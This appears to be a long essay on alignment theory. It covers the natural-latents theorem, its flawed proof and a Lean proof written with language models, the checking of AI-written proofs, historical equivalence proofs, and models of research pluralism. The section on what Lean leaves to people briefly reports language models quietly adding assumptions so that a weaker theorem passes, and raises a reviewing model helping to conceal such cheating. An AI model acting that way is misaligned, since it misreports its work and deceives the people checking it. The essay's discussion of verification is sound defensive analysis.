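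A deterministic natural latent is easy to find when the stochastic natural latent has no errors. The values of X1 and X2 then fall into blocks, with each value in only one block, and X1 and X2 are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the blocks overlap, and it is no longer obvious that a good label exists.

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in two posts on 21 and 22 August 2025. It turned stochastic errors of at most ε into deterministic errors of at most about 9ε. The first post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, concerns a latent L that either observable nearly suffices to recover. Someone looks only at X2 and draws a new latent L′ from the probabilities of L given X2. One of the two redundancy errors of L′ is then exactly zero, and the post argues in three steps that the other is at most 9ε:

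1. Replace L with a latent that equals L with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p, so it is enough to prove the result for tiny errors.
2. When the KL divergence from P to Q is tiny, approximate it by 2 Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice a squared straight-line distance.
3. Get from one distribution to another in three moves, each of length at most √(ε/2). The whole path has length at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

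The second post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, starts from latents with one error of zero and the best possible trade-off between the others. It argues that merging their overlapping values produces a deterministic latent.

The mistake is in step 2. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1, but step 1 shrinks both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose there are two outcomes, and P makes the rarer one 100 times as likely as Q does. As both probabilities shrink, the KL divergence approaches about 2.2 times the approximation. That factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

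Jeremy Gillen had commented under the first post that step 1 felt like magic and made him suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proof to get practice and to improve the constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they say they took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to verify it. Their counterexample had a ratio above 10, where the lemma allowed at most 9. Gillen first took it for a numerical error and spent a day looking for the bug. The two did also find a bug in their algebra software, and later switched to another package. With Lorell's help, they found other counterexamples where the ratio has no upper limit.

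The theorem was already in use when Wentworth and Lorell reported the flaw in October. They had introduced their September paper on natural latents by announcing that they had recently proved the theorem. The agreement theorem in that paper has its own short proof, so the flaw doesn't affect it. But they lost their reason for thinking that a theory of deterministic latents leaves out nothing important. They put the chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory at more than 80%.

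### Jensen–Shannon divergence

At the end of October, Lorell repaired the first half of the argument by measuring errors differently. Let M be the average of two distributions P and Q. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q and then draws a sample from the one chosen. The divergence is the information that the sample gives about the choice, so it never exceeds one bit.

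Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but neither KL divergence nor its square root does. The table compares three coins that show heads with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Measure | From 0.5 to 0.01 directly | From 0.5 to 0.1, then to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.33 | 0.74 + 0.21 = 0.95 |
| Square root of KL divergence | 1.53 | 0.86 + 0.46 = 1.32 |
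| Square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.53 | 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56 |

With the new measure, Lorell could follow a path like the one in the failed proof without approximating anything. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original latent's redundancy errors and ε_m its mediation error. A latent resampled from X1 has one redundancy error of zero, and its other redundancy error and its mediation error are at most

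(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)²

respectively. If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same figure as before.

This was a partial repair. A resampled latent can still be random, so the second half of the argument still needed a proof. Lorell was also unsure whether the program should switch to Jensen–Shannon errors, which don't add up the way KL errors do. One reader had a language model write code to search for counterexamples. The search found none, but the reader admitted they hadn't read the code.

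Gillen and Harwood went back to the original conjecture. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's. A deterministic latent can always be a constant, a copy of X or a copy of Y, so the best one's total error is at most the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X). For the 0.7 coin and its sensor, this bound is 0.425 bits. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the bound.

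A reader found a counterexample to this strategy. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so the lowest possible total error is zero, but all three quantities in the bound equal k bits. Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

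### The machine-checked proof

Lorell announced a proof in August 2026, after about a month of experiments in which language models wrote proofs in Lean. The proof shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The constant C was initially 1771. He did not publish a prose version because he thought the argument was too ugly.

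Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting the model Fable to prove the same thing. It produced a similar result, but he didn't trust it and asked for a formal version. He gave up after another week, in which the model found and fixed dozens of flaws, still unable to tell without a mechanical check how much of the argument was correct.

Once Lorell's proof was public, others improved it quickly. Fable brought the constant down to 698, and further work reduced it to 96 and then to below 7. Lorell's tests had suggested that the true constant was about 1.838, but a reader soon raised the lower bound to 1.948, and it is now above 2. Gillen and Harwood's searches, which included tens of hours of automated optimisation, had therefore missed the worst cases.

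The size of the constant C matters in practice. For the two batches of 1000 coin flips, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so with C = 1771 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 1771 bits. This guarantee is useless because a constant latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits. Longer batches share more information, but the amount grows so slowly that with C = 96 the guarantee would not improve on a constant latent until around 10⁵⁸ flips per batch. With C = 7, about 75,000 flips would be enough.

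### What Lean leaves to people

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a "type" and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks proofs. *Most of a Formal Proof is Forced* explains that the kernel accepts a candidate proof when the type it infers for the proof matches the stated goal. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether anyone could follow it.

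Somebody still has to check that the proof is complete. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile, and a file can introduce new axioms. An audit of the version with constant 698 found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms. But it found that the main theorem in the public files still had the constant 1771. The smaller constant had been proved for an intermediate quantity, and nobody had yet connected that result to the main theorem.

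It is harder to check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Language models sometimes add an assumption that makes their task easier, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. One reader had other models look for exploits in Lorell's proof, and they reported none. Another reader warned that a model reading AI-written text may start to think like the model that wrote it, so if the first model had cheated, the second might help conceal it.

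A reader provided better evidence. Before Lorell's announcement, he had written his own formal statement of the conjecture without using AI. Some short connecting code showed that Lorell's files prove that statement too. The reader also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate cheating. He could then accept the theorem without trusting anything an AI had written, because he had written the statement himself and software had checked the rest.

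Even a careful reader of the definitions can miss that a proof establishes a different result from the one intended. One researcher used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, then inspected the formal statements and approved them. He later noticed that he had proved a bound for weak natural latents, which need only be recoverable when any one observable is missing. He had meant to prove one for latents recoverable from each observable alone. A later version of the files covers both.

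The same gap appears outside alignment. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results from the literature. By its own count, 19 of the entries prove less than the results they are named after. The library labels these 19, but someone who saw only a theorem's name and a successful check could be misled.

Small changes to a statement can also decide whether it is true. The proved theorem compares latents by the sum of their errors. One researcher wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no larger than the stochastic one's and only the redundancy errors may grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample with a fair coin X and a noisy sensor Y. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. At 10% noise, its mediation error is 0.531(1 − λ) bits and its redundancy errors total 0.469λ bits. A constant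 latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than the stronger version allows. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, which is 1/λ times the stochastic latent's total, and this ratio grows without limit as λ shrinks.

A checked proof does not by itself explain why a theorem holds. Lorell said that he had not read the proof's internals carefully, and described this as both a drawback and an advantage of using Lean. When a reader asked why such a simple claim was so hard to prove, he had no answer. This is partly why he wants a constant close to the true one. If the true constant is about 2, a proof that yields 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds. A proof that constructs the deterministic latent would also be more useful than one that only shows it exists.

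### Infra-Bayesianism and factored sets

The difficulty with checking infra-Bayesian proofs has been their length more than a known false theorem. Kosoy and Appel put many of their original proofs in long appendices to blog posts. The later introductory series reworks some of these for credal sets. One original proof shows in three dense phases that a policy's expected value changes continuously with the policy, which implies that an optimal policy exists. The new version breaks most of this into separate lemmas. The series also proves that if any agent can learn all of the hypotheses, then so does an agent that is optimal under a prior giving every hypothesis some weight. Part of this proof differs from the original, so at least one other person has worked through the argument independently.

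The new version has a harmless slip that Lean would have caught. Two histories that first differ at time t are at distance d = γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. One lemma uses d instead of t in an inequality, which makes a claim in the proof false as written. A mathematician can see what the author meant and carry on, but in a long appendix readers may also pass over mistakes that matter.

Factored sets have much shorter proofs, but the definition of conditional orthogonality is hard to absorb. Soon after Garrabrant publicised the theory, a reader wrote that he knew of no public example of anyone showing that they understood it. He had only understood it himself an hour earlier. To help others, he described a flat metal sheet leaning across the corner of a room. Three coordinates give a point's position, a fourth gives the time, and the points on the sheet satisfy x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. Given that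 a point is on the sheet, the history of x₁ is {x₁, x₂, x₃}, because the equation links the three coordinates. The history of the time is still {x₄}. So the spatial coordinates are no longer orthogonal to each other, but they remain orthogonal to time.

Even this example went slightly beyond the theory, which then covered only finite sets. Garrabrant replied that he expected a finite number of factors to be enough for his results so far. Mayer's later proof of the fundamental theorem, and his extension of it to continuous quantities, are much stronger evidence that someone else understands the definition. Reproving a theorem by another method requires using its definitions, whereas a reader who finds no error may have missed one.

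### Peer review

The programs have also used ordinary peer review, to different degrees. The 2021 paper on agent incentives appeared at AAAI, and Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal world models appeared at ICLR. Both are large, refereed AI conferences. Wentworth and Lorell wrote an earlier version of their natural latents work for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment. They later called that paper "mediocre", mainly because its use of stochastic latents added a confusing caveat to every result.

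Refereeing doesn't reliably catch mathematical errors either. The 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem passed review at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Nine years later, two of its three authors co-wrote the paper disputing its solution. Gillen and Harwood spent 20 hours on one lemma because they wanted to build on it. A referee with several papers to read is unlikely to spend that long.

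### Which toolkits are cheapest to formalise?

Factored sets look like the easiest case. The original theory needs only finite sets, partitions and polynomials, all of which Lean's main library already contains. A program could also compute conditional histories for small examples, which would help people check their understanding of the definition.

Natural latents are nearly as convenient to formalise when the observables have finitely many values, because entropies are then finite sums. A 2023 Lean project led by Terence Tao had already formalised the basic facts about Shannon entropy. Continuous quantities, such as the exact bias of a coin, would take more work, and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover continuous observables.

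Proofs of regret bounds can use Lean libraries for statistical learning theory that appeared in 2026. These supply standard results on how far averages of random samples stray from their expected values, which proofs about bandits use constantly. Someone would still have to add credal sets, the adversary and the particular algorithm. Formalizing all of infra-Bayesianism would also require infradistributions, the weak topology and continuous maps between spaces of sets. This is feasible, since *formal-mathfin* already covers stochastic differential equations. The effort would go into writing dozens of new definitions and checking that each one matches what Kosoy and Appel intended.

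Other alignment theory has already gone through this process. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a Lean proof that a debate protocol works. In the protocol, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with limited time. The proof covers a mathematical model of the judge, and experiments are needed to test whether a human judge resembles that model.

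## What do earlier cases of rival formalisms proved equivalent show?

Researchers in other fields have proved rival formalisms equivalent. The best-known examples are the models of computation from the 1930s and the two versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s. A more recent example, from causal inference, involves mathematics that some alignment researchers already use.

### Models of computation

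Logicians in the 1930s wanted to prove that no mechanical procedure could solve certain problems, so they needed a definition of "mechanical procedure". They soon had several that looked nothing alike. Each can express the sensor's simple rule, Y = X XOR N.

The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church developed, contains nothing but functions. The expression λx.M stands for the function that takes an input x and returns M, and computing means putting the input in place of x. Even truth values have to be functions. "True" takes two inputs and returns the first, while "false" returns the second. XOR is then

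λx.λn. x (n false true) n

The part in brackets is the opposite of n. x selects that opposite if x is true, and n itself if x is false. Numbers are functions too. The number 3, for example, applies another function three times.

A general recursive function is a function on the natural numbers whose values all follow from a finite list of equations. Kurt Gödel gave this definition in lectures in 1934, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the main equations for XOR are

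xor(0, n) = n

xor(x + 1, n) = 1 − xor(x, n)

so xor(1, 1) = 1 − xor(0, 1) = 0. Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, later gave an equivalent definition that builds these functions out of very simple ones. One of his building steps is an unlimited search for the smallest number with a given property.

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. To compute XOR, the machine starts in a state called "even" and reads the squares that contain x and n, switching between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. At the next blank square it writes 1 if its state is "odd" and 0 if it is "even".

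Church and Kleene proved that the lambda calculus defines exactly the general recursive functions, and Kleene published the details in 1936. In 1937 Turing published a proof that his machines compute the same functions. Such proofs work by simulation. A Turing machine can hold a lambda expression on its tape, find a function next to its input, substitute the input into the function, and repeat. A recursive function can encode the machine's tape, state and position as one number, compute each step by arithmetic, and search for the first step at which the machine has stopped. The lambda calculus can express that arithmetic and search. These simulations form a circle, so whatever one model can compute, the others can too.

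Gödel wanted more than agreement between definitions. Two equivalent definitions can leave out the same kind of procedure. When Church proposed in 1934 that the lambda calculus captured everything a person could calculate by following rules, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he was not sure that his own recursive functions captured it either. Turing persuaded him by analysing how a person calculates on paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only a few squares at a glance and be in only finitely many states of mind. Turing argued that any procedure within these limits breaks down into steps that one of his machines could perform. Because the other definitions were proved equivalent to Turing's, his argument supported them too.

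Turing machines and the lambda calculus kept separate uses after they were proved equivalent. Computer scientists usually measure running time and memory on Turing machines, where it is obvious how much work each step takes. In the lambda calculus, a single substitution can copy a long expression many times. But the lambda calculus is much better for reasoning about programs, and Lean's language descends from it.

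### Matrix and wave mechanics

Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed matrix mechanics in 1925. It represents a particle's position and momentum as infinite tables of numbers, Q and P. Each entry of Q corresponds to a jump between two energy levels of an atom, and the square of its size gives the intensity of the light involved. A physicist has to find tables that satisfy

PQ − QP = −iħ

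(times the identity matrix), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and that make the energy matrix zero everywhere off its diagonal. The diagonal entries are then the possible energies.

Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics, from early 1926, describes an electron by a function ψ spread over space. In one dimension, ψ satisfies

−(ħ²/2m) ψ″ + Vψ = Eψ

where m is the mass, V the potential energy and E the total energy. Well-behaved solutions exist only for certain values of E, much as a violin string vibrates only at certain frequencies. Schrödinger thought of the electron as a cloud of charge, whereas Heisenberg rejected such pictures altogether. Yet both theories gave an oscillator energies of 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, in units of Planck's constant times its frequency. The older quantum theory had given whole numbers.

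Schrödinger offered an explanation in March 1926. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Represent position by multiplication by q, and momentum by the operation −iħ d/dq. These obey the same rule as the matrices, since −iħ(qψ)′ + iħqψ′ = −iħψ.
2. Choose orthogonal functions φ₁, φ₂, … out of which every other function can be built. Any operation A then becomes a matrix with entries ∫ φⱼ* A φₖ dq, and products of operations become products of matrices.
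3. Let the φs be the solutions of the wave equation. The energy matrix is then diagonal, and the matrices for position and momentum satisfy the equations of matrix mechanics.

Anyone who has solved the wave equation has therefore solved the matrix problem. *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics* (2008) recounts that Wolfgang Pauli described the same construction in a letter to Jordan that April. Schrödinger also claimed the converse, that the matrices determine the wave functions, but he only sketched an argument for it and admitted in a footnote that he had not shown that every matrix has a corresponding operation. According to *Chasing Individuation* (2016), physicists fully understood how to get from matrices to wave functions only after further work by Paul Dirac, Jordan and John von Neumann.

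Von Neumann, who worked on the problem between 1927 and 1932, treated a matrix as a partial description of an operation on infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Every wave function has such a list, made up of the amounts cₙ of each φₙ that it contains, and

∫ |ψ|² dq = Σ |cₙ|²

A theorem by Frigyes Riesz and Ernst Fischer guarantees that every such list also comes from a wave function, which is unique for all practical purposes. So lists and wave functions are two coordinate systems for the same space. The theorem was already about twenty years old, according to the notes to *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics. Annotated Translations* (2024).

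Muller argues that Schrödinger could not have proved matrix mechanics and wave mechanics equivalent in 1926, because they were not yet equivalent. Matrix mechanics had nothing to represent an atom's state. Wave mechanics had no law of change over time until June, and it could not predict the intensities of spectral lines until Schrödinger added a rule modelled on the matrix formula, in the same paper as his proof. The theories also disagreed about a possible experiment. Wave mechanics implied that a detector covering part of an electron's cloud of charge should register part of its charge, and nothing in matrix mechanics suggested such a result. By Muller's count, the only spectral measurements that both theories had explained were four frequencies of hydrogen. The equivalence that physicists now accept holds between later versions, after Born and Pauli replaced the cloud of charge with probabilities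 and von Neumann gave matrix mechanics a space of states.

*Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, a reply to Muller, objects that Schrödinger had a more modest goal. He mainly wanted to show that the two theories gave the same stable energy levels for Bohr's atom, and constructing matrices from wave functions was enough for that. Taschetto and Correa da Silva (2024), in *The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics*, agree with Muller that the theories were not equivalent in March 1926, but they question his criticism of Schrödinger's translation. Muller thinks Schrödinger introduced the momentum operation only for the equivalence proof, while they argue that it was already implicit in Schrödinger's first derivation of the wave equation. If so, the early agreement between the theories was no accident, because both contained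 the rule for PQ − QP from the start.

In *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)* (1999), Muller retracts his earlier claim that equivalence in Schrödinger's intended sense holds for the modern theories. Some solutions of the wave equation, including the simplest ones for hydrogen, are not smooth enough for the construction Schrödinger had in mind. This does not affect von Neumann's result. The dispute is largely about what Schrödinger meant, and both sides accept that he did not prove a complete equivalence.

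Matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics were equivalent but not equally useful. Physicists had centuries of practice with differential equations, and even the founders of matrix mechanics adopted Schrödinger's equation. *The Hydrogen Atom* (2015) notes how hard Pauli had to work to solve hydrogen with matrices. But matrices are the natural tool for spin, which has finitely many possible values and is not a function of position and momentum.

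### Potential outcomes and structural causal models

Statisticians who follow Donald Rubin describe causation with a table of what would happen to each person under each treatment, called potential outcomes. Judea Pearl instead derives potential outcomes from a structural causal model by replacing the functions that determine some variables with constants. Pearl has claimed that the two approaches are equivalent, but some of his critics say his comparison leaves out whatever his own approach cannot express.

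Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, give an exact answer for structural models that have one solution under every intervention. Each of these models produces a table of potential outcomes. A table comes from such a model if and only if someone can extend it to all possible interventions without breaking two rules:

- **Composition:** forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
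- **Reversibility:** if forcing Z to be z makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to be y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y when nobody forces either.

A table can break the composition rule when its variables are too coarse. Suppose the coin shows heads and the sensor reads 1. A technician then forces the coin to show heads by taping it down, but the tape blocks the sensor, which now reads 0. Under the composition rule, the reading should not have changed, because the coin was already showing heads. The violation disappears once the model distinguishes taped heads from untaped heads. Ibeling and Icard prove that every violation can be explained this way, because every table of potential outcomes is a coarser description of one that a structural model can produce.

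Their comparison also exposed a hidden assumption. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to take a drug or not, but some ignore the assignment. A standard method estimates the drug's average effect on those who comply by dividing the assignment's effect on health by its effect on drug-taking. Researchers usually justify the method by assuming that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned and that the assignment affects health only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of tables that satisfy both assumptions and match on everything an experiment could measure. The method gives 1/2 for all of them, but the true effect ranges from 1/2 to 3/4.

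The missing assumption is that the drug's effect on a person is the same whether or not the experimenters also fix that person's assignment. An early paper on the method introduced this as a matter of notation. In a structural model it follows from the second assumption and composition, so someone who uses only structural models would never have to state it.

Ibeling and Icard compared the two approaches in a neutral language for probabilities of potential outcomes, which has an interpretation in both. Each approach still has assumptions that are hard to state in the other. A causal graph cannot express the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and a list of facts about individuals cannot express the independences in a graph.

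### Do the same conditions hold in alignment?

These proofs were possible because the rivals in each case were trying to capture the same thing. Church, Gödel and Turing wanted to define the functions that people can calculate by rules, the physicists wanted to predict spectra, and both schools of causal inference want to know what an intervention would do. Their results were also precise enough to compare. Physicists could check, for example, whether both theories put an oscillator's lowest energy at half a unit. And some people knew both formalisms well. Kleene was trained in the lambda calculus and attended Gödel's lectures, and von Neumann knew Göttingen's physicists and its mathematics.

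Researchers in the alignment programs meet the precision condition better than the physicists of 1926 did, because they state theorems with explicit assumptions. Some of them, such as Eisenstat, also know more than one toolkit.

Heisenberg and Schrödinger reached the same energies from assumptions that seemed to contradict each other, which gave physicists reason to think there was an equivalence to prove. The alignment programs mostly study different subjects, such as guaranteed rewards, translatable concepts and the order of variables, so an equivalence proof would have nothing to equate. They would agree on the probabilities for the coin and the sensor, but only because they all use ordinary probability theory.

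When alignment formalisms describe the same thing, researchers have found translations between them. The closest current parallel to the earlier cases is condensation and natural latents, which both describe shared concepts. Another pair, causal graphs and factored spaces, describes causal order.

The analogy with computation also fails because Church, Kleene and Turing could ignore efficiency. Their theorems hold even if a simulation takes a billion times as many steps as the original. A translation for alignment would often have to preserve rates and the size of errors. If it turned a regret bound of √T into one proportional to T, or a redundancy error of 0.01 bits into one of 10 bits, the translated theorem would usually be useless.

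Gödel's objection applies even more strongly to alignment research. Proving two theories of concepts equivalent would not show that either describes the concepts people use. Turing could appeal to everyone's experience of doing sums, and physicists could measure spectra. Alignment researchers have no similar set of agreed examples of agents or concepts, and nobody has given an analysis of either that persuades sceptics the way Turing's analysis of computation persuaded Gödel.

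The programs mostly answer different questions, so Schrödinger's rule for intensities may be a better precedent for them than his equivalence proof. He took a result his own theory lacked, restated it in terms of wave functions, and used it before anyone had shown the two theories were equivalent.

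## Does having many formalisms help or hinder the field?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a research community does better when its members share one approach or divide among several. Most of their examples come from chemistry and medicine, but some of their models are general enough to apply to alignment theory.

### Dividing the work

Suppose everyone agrees that method A is more likely than method B to solve a problem. Each researcher then has a good reason to choose A, so nobody tries B, and the whole community fails if A fails. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how many people should work on each method. In his simplest model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

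p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few recruits achieve little. For simplicity, he assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed.

In the table, p is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The first two rows use the formula with k = 0.2. In the last two, a method needs ten people to reach its full potential.

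| How effort pays off | People available | Chance of success if all choose A | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recruits help most | 5 | 0.32 | 0.33 (4 and 1) |
| First recruits help most | 20 | 0.49 | 0.70 (11 and 9) |
| Critical mass needed | 5 | 0.25 | 0.18 (4 and 1) |
| Critical mass needed | 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 (10 and 10) |

Twenty people should divide their work among several formalisms, whether or not each formalism needs a critical mass of researchers to make progress. Five people gain almost nothing by splitting up, and they lose a good deal if a critical mass is needed.

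Alignment theory is closer to the second situation. *Natural abstractions* estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time equivalents work on theories of concepts, a heading that covers natural latents, condensation and factored space models combined. One person can invent a formalism, but it probably takes several more to check it, extend it and find uses for it.

Kitcher also asked what would persuade anyone to work on B, and his answer was ambition. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, B becomes more attractive as more people work on A. In the second row of the table, 20 prize-seekers would settle at 14 on A and 6 on B, for a success rate of 0.68. In the fourth row, they could all get stuck on A, because the first person to leave would cut their own chance of the prize from 0.025 to about 0.008. Kitcher's remedy was for several people to move at once,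 as when a laboratory director changes direction and takes the graduate students along.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, defends a stronger pluralism. In *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, Kusch (2015) summarises Chang's claim that science progresses better when a discipline keeps several "systems of practice" for studying the same part of nature, even if they are incommensurable. Chang's main example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought materials released when they burned. He argues that chemists gave the theory up too quickly and later had to rediscover some of its insights. Aarhus University's announcement of a talk on the limits of his view divides his arguments into those for tolerating rival systems and those for interaction between them. Alignment theorists mostly practise tolerance already, since it only requires leaving one another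 alone, but interaction requires people who understand more than one system.

Kitcher argues for working on different ideas, which doesn't require a different notation for each. Eisenstat and Wentworth differ in their philosophy, but both express their theories in terms of entropy, which made the theories much easier to compare. Kitcher's A and B are also competing ways to answer the same question, whereas most of the alignment programs address different questions. For example, if infra-Bayesianism fails, a theory of natural latents will not provide the missing regret bounds.

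### Zollman's model

Another argument for keeping groups apart is that unlucky results spread quickly in a well-connected community. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and are unsure whether a new one is better. Their probabilities that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly by chance, with results that have probability 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

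When all four see both results, each multiplies their odds by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. Their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, and because using it produces no data about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own trial, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

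The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process on a network:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
2. Each uses whichever method they think is better, typically for 1,000 trials. The old method works with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.501, but the researchers think the new one might instead be 0.499.
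3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours, and updates by Bayes' rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone has abandoned the new method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

In Zollman's simulations with ten researchers, the community settles on the better method in about 89% of runs if everyone sees all the results, and in about 97% if the researchers sit in a circle and see only their two neighbours' results. The circle takes much longer to settle because it slows the spread of good results as well as misleading ones. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

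Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, raising the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.51 shrank the circle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 0.525 eliminated the advantage. Adding researchers also reduced it. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the fully connected network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle always reached it but took 1,977.

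The benefit of isolation is therefore largest when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues note that isolation is odd advice in these cases, because this is when researchers most need each other's data. They suggest keeping communication open and relying on people who keep exploring an unpopular option, or on stricter standards of evidence for settling a question. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of the field, accepts that diversity helps mainly with hard problems and adds that the ways of preserving it can delay consensus and sometimes polarise a community. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) also warns that communities suffer when they are slow to agree on a successful theory.

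Alignment theory has few researchers and hard problems, like the communities that benefit in Zollman's model, but its evidence is different. Zollman's researchers can be misled because their evidence is noisy, and a correct proof isn't noisy in that way. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a judgement about whether a framework is promising, since a few early disappointments could turn everyone against it.

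A language barrier also differs from a sparse network. In the circle, everyone eventually hears and understands each result, but outsiders may never learn of a result they cannot read. Zollman later found that a community can preserve diversity by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs, but that a community with both stays divided indefinitely instead of settling on the truth. Researchers who are strongly attached to their own toolkit and seldom read work in others may be close to having both.

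### The costs of separate languages

Thomas Kuhn, who introduced the idea of a scientific paradigm, argued that optics had none before Newton. Writers on optics shared no body of accepted belief, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose which observations to explain. Kuhn thought these writers were scientists but that their combined work was something less than science. Agent foundations looks similar in some ways. In February 2026, more than seven years after *Embedded Agency* first appeared online, Wyeth was still discussing the claim that gave his post its title, "We are confused about agency".

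In *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, Chang (2024) describes Kuhn's "normal science", the routine work a field does once it has a paradigm, as inherently monist. But Kuhn's history of optics also gives pluralism some support. He says Newton drew concepts and techniques from all the earlier schools, so a field may need competing schools before it can have a good paradigm.

De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that Kitcher's model covers only scientists who share a standard, meaning a common set of concepts and methods. Between standards, people have to learn new techniques and get to know a new community before they can compete. In their model, each scientist contributes in every period to the standard with the highest score:

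score = personal preference + c × the standard's share of recent output

A researcher might have a preference of 0.6 for a standard with 20% of the output and 0.3 for one with 80%. That researcher stays with the smaller standard only if c, which measures how strongly researchers follow the crowd, is below 0.5. Simulated communities stay divided when c is 0, but one standard eventually takes over completely when c is 1 or more, and it may not be the best one. In simulations with 500 scientists and five standards, this took an average of 66 periods, but about 390 to 520 when scientists grew attached to the standard they had invested in.

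The effort of learning a new formalism can keep a community divided for a long time, but it can also keep everyone using a poor one. De Langhe and Greiff treat the standards in their model as completely incompatible, and suggest extending the model to include "gateways" between them. The translation between natural latents and condensation is such a gateway.

Infra-Bayesianism was hard enough to learn that the program advertised a paid job for someone to explain it. One reader of the advertisement had given up after four posts of the original sequence, and wrote "I still don't know what an inframeasure actually is in words." The same reader guessed that even if the theory proved as important as causal graphs, it would take decades to become widely known. LessWrong's index of agent foundations lists a beginner's video series from 2022, a non-technical explanation from 2023 and Brittany Gelb's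 introductory series from 2025. Gelb's five explanatory posts have an estimated reading time of 79 minutes, plus 24 for the proofs, but most people would need longer.

Proofs also get few comments. By September 2026, none of Gelb's four posts of proofs had a single comment, and the first two of Kosoy's 2026 papers on sequence prediction had two between them. "We are confused about agency" had 37. Comments are a poor measure of who has checked a proof, since a reader who finds no errors may not comment. But the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof was found only because two outsiders worked through it, and most proofs in the field have no such readers.

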